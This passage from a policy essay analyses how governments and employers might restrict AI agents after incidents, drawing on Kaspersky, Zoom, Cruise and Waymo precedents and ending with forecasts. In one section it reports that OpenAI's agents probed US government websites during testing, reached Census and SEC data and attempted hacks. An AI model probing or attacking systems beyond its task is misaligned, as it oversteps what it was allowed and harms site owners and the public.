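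Standards for giving agents their own identities are unfinished. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft published in February for the US standards agency NIST, drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). NIST is still collecting comments. Some vendors have moved ahead. In October, Microsoft announced controls that monitor risky agents and restrict their access (Abdullahi, 2026, *Microsoft's New Security Tools Can Restrict AI Agents That Go Off Track*).

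Cancelling access is quick only once somebody knows it is needed. The web-hosting company Vercel (2026) traced a break-in to Context.ai, an outside AI tool that one of its employees used. The intruder broke into Context.ai, used it to take over the employee's Google account, and then read settings that Vercel stored for its customers, some of which contained passwords and keys. The security firm Trend Micro dates the first use of the stolen access to March 2026. Vercel warned the public on 19 April, so the intruder had between 19 and 49 days before the warning.

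Vercel also told customers to replace the stolen keys before deleting their accounts, because the keys might still give access to other systems after the accounts were gone. Ivanti's customers had faced the same problem in 2024, and for them too, disconnecting the product took less time than the rest of the cleanup. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October, almost six months after its first warning.

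Logs can also be misleading. In the purchasing scenario, the attacker acts through an agent that the company trusts, so the records look normal and the company takes longer to notice. When several agents pass work between them, it may be hard to tell which one made a mistake. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance therefore recommends that agents be unable to change the logs.

The argument about paying for models is weaker, because some models are free and run on the user's own computer. But an agent with a free model and no work login can reach only what is on that computer. An institution that issues separate logins to agents can probably block an agent from its systems much faster than agencies removed Kaspersky, though it can do little about data that has already left them.

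### Which agents resemble Kaspersky or Zoom

An AI agent resembles Kaspersky's antivirus program when one distrusted vendor runs all of it, including the model, the framework and the servers. If a company in a rival state sold a ready-made assistant that staff connected to their work email, the 2017 argument for banning Kaspersky would apply almost unchanged. Banning the product by name would also work, because it would remove all the parts together.

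Zoom is a better comparison for packaged agents such as Microsoft's Copilot or the coding agent Cursor, whose vendors nobody suspects of serving a hostile state. A fault in one of these products can have a clear fix, and the vendor has customers to lose. An institution can suspend the product, ask for the fix and then bring the product back. The fix may have to come from someone other than the vendor, though, such as the hosting company in the PocketOS case.

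Frameworks that people run themselves, such as OpenClaw, and the scripts they write at work resemble neither Kaspersky nor Zoom. No single company controls every copy, so there is no vendor for a hostile government to compel. The main danger is the combination of access that each user grants, which a developer cannot fix. The US Senate's limit on what AI tools can reach fits these agents better. It has no obvious end date, since nobody is working on a fix that would make it unnecessary. CISA's 2026 order on unsupported network devices is a closer precedent because it covers any device in a dangerous condition, regardless of brand.

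One agent can also fall into two of these groups. If staff at a US civilian agency ran OpenClaw with a model hosted on DeepSeek's servers, the July order would require the agency to remove the model. If the agency then switched to a different model, it would still have to decide which files and accounts OpenClaw could reach.

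## What to expect after the next serious agent incident

In late September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had targeted US government websites during testing. *OpenAI's agents targeted and infiltrated US government websites* (Moon, 2026) lists sites run by the Commerce Department, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Department of Education. The agents reached Census and SEC data and tried to hack the education site, according to *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Former officials had warned in August of such intrusions.

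The research group Transluce then looked for similar cases. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents had probed sites belonging to the White House, several federal departments, and agencies in five states. Agents also made two crude hacking attempts, one on the US education department and one on Canada's national library and archives. Both failed, and the researchers found no case of an agent obtaining non-public data.

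No government is known to have banned OpenAI's agents over this incident. On 29 September the White House announced an executive order and an accord with AI companies, and the vice president praised working with the companies instead of regulating them (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Officials had presumably been negotiating the accord before the disclosure, so it is weak evidence of how they reacted. Its commitments had no dates until early December, when six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for technical controls a month later. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

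A similar outcome is likely after any agent incident that does no visible damage. For worse incidents, the closest precedent is the driverless car, which also acts by itself. One California agency has restricted driverless cars several times.

### Cruise and Waymo in California

Cruise was a driverless taxi company controlled by the carmaker General Motors. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had let it run 300 driverless cars in San Francisco, then halved that number in August 2023 after one collided with a fire truck, according to NACS's *Cruise Self-Driving Cars Suspended in San Francisco* (2023). On 2 October, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian along the road after another company's or person's vehicle hit her. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless service and driverless testing 22 days later.

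The crash was only part of the reason for Cruise's suspension. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) also accuses the company of misrepresenting safety information, and another state regulator alleged that Cruise had covered up details of the crash for more than two weeks. The suspension had no set length, but the DMV gave Cruise a list of steps for getting the permits back and let it keep testing with a safety driver in the car.

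Cruise stopped its driverless cars nationwide two days after the order. It replaced its leaders, cut about a quarter of its staff, and never resumed driverless service in California. On 10 December 2024, about thirteen and a half months after the suspension, GM announced that it would stop funding the business (Mathews, 2024, *General Motors to stop funding its Cruise robotaxi business*).

The suspension probably hastened Cruise's end, but the company was in trouble anyway. KQED's *After Losing Billions, GM Ends Effort to Develop Cruise Robotaxis* reports operating losses of more than $10 billion since 2016, on revenue of less than $500 million. GM blamed growing competition and the cost of expanding. A richer or more profitable company might have survived the same suspension.

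Waymo, owned by Alphabet, received a much narrower order in November 2026. On 5 November three of its driverless cars entered a construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. On 11 November California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV did not announce the order until 17 November, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026).

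The order bound Waymo only in California, where its cars kept serving city streets. But ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reported that the company stopped commercial freeway rides the same day in every market that had them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Both companies went further than the regulator required. A company that runs the same software everywhere has little to gain from defending it in Texas while California's regulator calls it dangerous.

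California's ban on Waymo's freeway rides will last until Waymo shows the DMV that it has fixed the problem. A similar condition has already failed once. Waymo's cars drove into construction zones on 18 May, and the DMV acted in November because the restrictions and fixes made after May had not prevented a repeat (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026). This was Waymo's second halt to freeway rides in the state in 2026 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*), so the first had lasted less than six months. The same thing happened with Ivanti's gateways, where a repair satisfied the conditions but a related failure followed within a year or two.

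The freeway ban may not have made anyone safer. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports Waymo's finding that its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. If that held on freeways, human drivers would be about 5.6 times as risky (1 ÷ 0.18), and every rider who switched to an ordinary taxi would add to the risk of injury. But the figure is Waymo's own, most of the miles behind it were probably on city streets, and some riders will still take a robotaxi by a slower route. The DMV was also concerned about road workers, whom a low average crash rate doesn't protect if the cars drive into their work zones.

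### How a licence limits software without banning it

California requires a permit to run driverless cars on public roads, so the DMV can attach terms to the permit and tighten them later. In three years it has changed how many cars a company may run, whether a person must sit in the car, and which roads the car may use. An agency that could only allow or ban a product would have had to leave Waymo on the freeways or take it off every street in the state.

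A permit also puts the burden of proof on the company. Waymo must show that its fix works before it returns to the freeways, and the DMV does not have to prove that the next trip would cause harm. Companies have a strong reason to report accidents honestly, because lying to the regulator can get the permit suspended.

An employer can treat its own agents much the same way by limiting which accounts they can reach. A hospital could let an agent book appointments but not change prescriptions, then widen its access after six months without errors. But no public body can do this for everyone who uses a particular agent. Licensing would also be a poor fit for OpenClaw. The DMV's orders work because one company controls the whole fleet and can stop it, but thousands of people run their own copies of OpenClaw, and a regulator would have to license each of them.

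### The powers governments already have

US officials have several powers over agents, but each covers only some users. CISA's directives bind civilian agencies, and the 2018 supply-chain law also covers contractors. The trade power that the Commerce Department used against Kaspersky in 2024 can stop sales to the public, but it was written for vendors under the influence of foreign adversaries. Export controls cut off access to two Anthropic models in June 2026. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misleads its customers, though its settlement with Zoom came seven months after the flaws became public.

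The executive branch has avoided claiming a general power over models. The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave CISA, the NSA and the Treasury 60 days to set up a process for handling the most capable models. Companies take part voluntarily, and the order creates no licence or approval requirement, according to Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*. In a social media post quoted by Fortune (2026), the White House wrote that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models".

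In the EU, a data protection authority can restrict an agent that mishandles personal data, and Italy's took ten days to restrict ChatGPT. Under the EU's AI Act, a national authority that finds an AI system dangerous can order the company to fix, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. But the authority has to evaluate the system first, which could take much longer. The European Commission can also ask the maker of a general-purpose model to restrict or withdraw it, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine a maker that refuses. These powers fit a packaged agent with a known supplier much better than a script that an employee wrote.

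Many of the newer rules on advanced AI would give no one the power to stop an agent. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus among US states and other governments on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. Publication may help investigators after an accident, but it would not let them shut the agent down.

A Chinese ban could affect the most users. China's 2023 rules on generative AI let regulators order a company to suspend a public service and have network operators block a foreign one. Authorities also instruct state employers privately, as they did over OpenClaw. Those instructions came about five weeks after the industry ministry's first warning, so China's wide powers have not made it faster than CISA or California's DMV.

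### What the US bills would add

Three bills on advanced AI were before Congress in early December 2026. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. It would make developers liable when a model does something unintended that harms a third party, and would let officials cap how fast a developer's models gain capabilities.
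- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and would rely on independent organisations to do the testing.
- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would also use independent testers but sets no binding federal safety standards.

Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. That seems to conflict with an executive order that requires no approval, but both can be true if companies feel unable to refuse a government request. They may feel that way because of the June export controls.

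The bills would help with some incidents far more than others. An emergency order to halt a model would help if the model itself were the danger, and liability would give developers a reason to prevent harm to outsiders. Neither would do much about a flaw in a framework like OpenClaw, or about a bank that gave an agent too much access. Under SAFE, only the Commerce Secretary's halting orders would be available almost at once, and most of the bill's other measures would take 18 months to start.

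### Where nobody can act quickly

Several kinds of user fall outside all of these powers. In the US, no federal agency can order a private firm without government contracts to disconnect an American AI agent immediately; CISA can only advise it to. The same is true of many essential private services, unless their industry's regulator has authority over the software they use as well as the service.

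Households are even harder to protect, because no employer manages their computers. A company that hosts a model can cut off their access to it, but nobody can withdraw a free model that people have already downloaded. Owners of the websites that agents probed in 2026 could block the traffic, but they had no quick way to make the agents' operators stop.

For most private users, the fastest response will therefore come from a vendor acting on its own, as Waymo did outside California. A vendor can refuse to act until a court or regulator finds a law that applies.

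### When a crisis leads to lasting rules

A government can issue an emergency order in a day, but a new law takes longer, and by then people may have lost interest. *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), by the economist Anthony Downs, describes how a dramatic event alarms the public and people demand a solution, then turn to something else when they discover what it would cost.

Political scientists have studied why some disasters change the law. John Kingdon, in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), argued that change comes when a recognised problem, a worked-out proposal and a favourable political mood coincide, usually briefly. Thomas Birkland compared hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster* (1997) and found that a disaster leads to more change when organised groups already have proposals and can use the event to press for them.

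For example, Congress had argued for more than a decade about who should pay for oil spills when the Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. The spill made further delay embarrassing, and the Oil Pollution Act became law 17 months later.

AI policy had already met two of Kingdon's three conditions by late 2026. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) traces a sharp change in the US debate to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking abilities. In July, members of both parties introduced the first version of the FRONTIER Act, which would have let a cabinet secretary suspend a model's development or deployment, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. By September, senators from both parties were pressing for a vote on another bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

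Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Eight months after the Mythos announcement, attention had not faded the way Downs would predict, because new incidents kept renewing it, but no comprehensive law had passed.

A long outage would be the incident most likely to lead to a binding federal law. Everyone would hear about it immediately, it would hurt people who had never chosen to use an agent, and Congress would have draft bills ready. If an agent cut off power, water or payments for a million people for several days, the chance of such a law within 18 months might be about one in two. After a data leak at one employer, the chance is probably below one in twenty, since the public may never hear of it.

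An institution created after a crisis can disappear. An executive order issued after the SolarWinds breach set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021. The board published its criticism of Microsoft in 2024, and the government dismissed all its members in January 2025. The statute Congress passed to exclude Kaspersky has lasted more than twice as long as the board did.

### Four forecasts

These forecasts cover incidents before the end of 2028. Their ranges are based on the earlier comparison of cases by speed, scope and duration, adjusted by rough judgement. "Order" means a public instruction to stop or limit use, excluding ordinary patch deadlines.

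| | Flaw in one popular agent | Staff leak data through agents | Rival state's agent sends data home | Agent causes a long outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an order within 60 days | 30% | 20% | 90% | 50% |
| First to act | Employers, then CISA | The employer that lost the data | Single agencies or state governors | The company running the service |
| Days to the first order | 0–12 | 7–45 | 3–14, then 2–9 months for one covering all civilian agencies | 0–1 for the company, 5–25 for a regulator |
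| Scope | Affected versions on work devices | One employer, often only some jobs | Government devices, then contractors and products built on its model | One company's agent in one kind of work |
| Duration | Under six weeks if a vendor supplies the agent, over six months if staff install it themselves | 3–18 months | At least two years | 1–6 months, longer if the vendor hid facts |
| Total risk | Falls for a while | Falls if staff have an approved agent | Falls slightly | Could rise or fall |

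The forecast for a flaw is based on SolarWinds, Ivanti, Zoom and OpenClaw. The low end of the 0-to-12-day range comes from CISA's same-night order on SolarWinds Orion, and the high end comes from the Korean bans on OpenClaw. The chance of an order is only 30% because CISA handles most exploited flaws by setting a repair deadline. Packaged agents should return quickly, as Zoom did, but the Korean bans on OpenClaw are not known to have ended after ten months. The forecast of a quick return would be wrong if most institutions that suspended a packaged agent still barred it three months after a patch. Risk would probably fall only temporarily, as it did with Ivanti.

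A leak by staff is the hardest kind of incident to check, because most employers would keep it quiet. Samsung took about a month to restrict chatbots, and the US House took almost 18 months to let Copilot back. A ban today would probably be shorter than Samsung's three years, because vendors now sell agents with access controls and a manager can approve one as soon as someone asks. Goldman Sachs's limits suggest that employers will increasingly bar staff in some jobs from using agents instead of barring everyone. The effect on total risk depends mostly on how many staff keep using banned agents in secret, which is less attractive when they have an approved one. If several large employers banned all agents for two years after a leak, that would count against this forecast.

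The forecast about a rival state's agent is the most confident of the four. Texas banned DeepSeek from state devices 11 days after the company released its R1 model, without proof that the app had passed anyone's data to the Chinese government. Evidence of an agent sending files to its home country would remove the main reason for waiting, and DHS now has an order it can copy, so the forecast expects action within months, compared with a year and a half for DeepSeek. Trade diplomacy could still delay a ban, as it may have in June, when the White House held off on blacklisting DeepSeek. Beijing would probably treat an American agent the same way. A U.S. ban would have little benefit because many agencies already avoid Chinese AI products and have good substitutes. The forecast would be wrong if the agent returned to government devices within two years under the same owner.

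The estimates for an outage come mainly from Cruise and Waymo. The operator would switch the agent off within hours to restore service. A regulator would follow with an order only in an industry where it already licenses the operator, so the chance of a public order is about even. The PocketOS deletion led to no known ban. Officials blamed old technology when a fault grounded flights across the US for more than four hours in November 2026. Establishing an agent's part in such a failure might take weeks, which could delay any order.

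Disconnecting an agent after an outage reduces risk if experienced staff can run the system by hand. If the operator has already let those people go, whatever replaces the agent may be slower and make more mistakes. The forecast also implies that a vendor will pause its agent more widely than any regulator requires. A vendor that kept selling the same agent to similar services after a regulator's order would be evidence against the forecast.

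### Reasons to distrust the forecasts

The record contains very few cases. Both driverless-car orders came from one agency in one state, each within 22 days of the incident that prompted it. A regulator that acted that quickly only 22% of the time would still do so twice in a row about 5% of the time, so two cases can't rule out that regulators usually take much longer. We also know only about the bans that reached the news.

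Agents are also spreading faster than earlier software did. OpenClaw went from release to restrictions by Chinese state employers in about four months, while Kaspersky had sold antivirus software for two decades before the US government removed it. If an agent runs a company's payments or support desk when something goes wrong, disconnecting it may harm the company more than the incident did. Agencies kept Microsoft's email after the 2023 breach for much the same reason. In that case, the forecasts would overstate both the chance of an order and how long it would last. A vendor may also replace a faulty model with a new version before a regulator has finished studying it.

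An employer's ban on agents won't stop attackers from using them, for example to look for weak passwords. Suppose half of the employer's risk from agents comes from its own staff's use and half from attackers' agents. In the earlier hypothetical case where most users switch to something safer, a ban cuts the risk from staff use by 42%, so it would cut the total by only 21%. If the employer's security team had been using the banned agent to find and fix flaws, losing it could raise the risk from attackers, and a 42% increase in that risk would cancel the whole benefit.

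This problem most affects the forecast about a flaw. Once attackers know how to hijack a popular agent, they can keep using the method against households and small firms that were never ordered to disconnect it. An institution could disconnect its own copies within a day and still receive fraudulent messages from its customers' hijacked agents.
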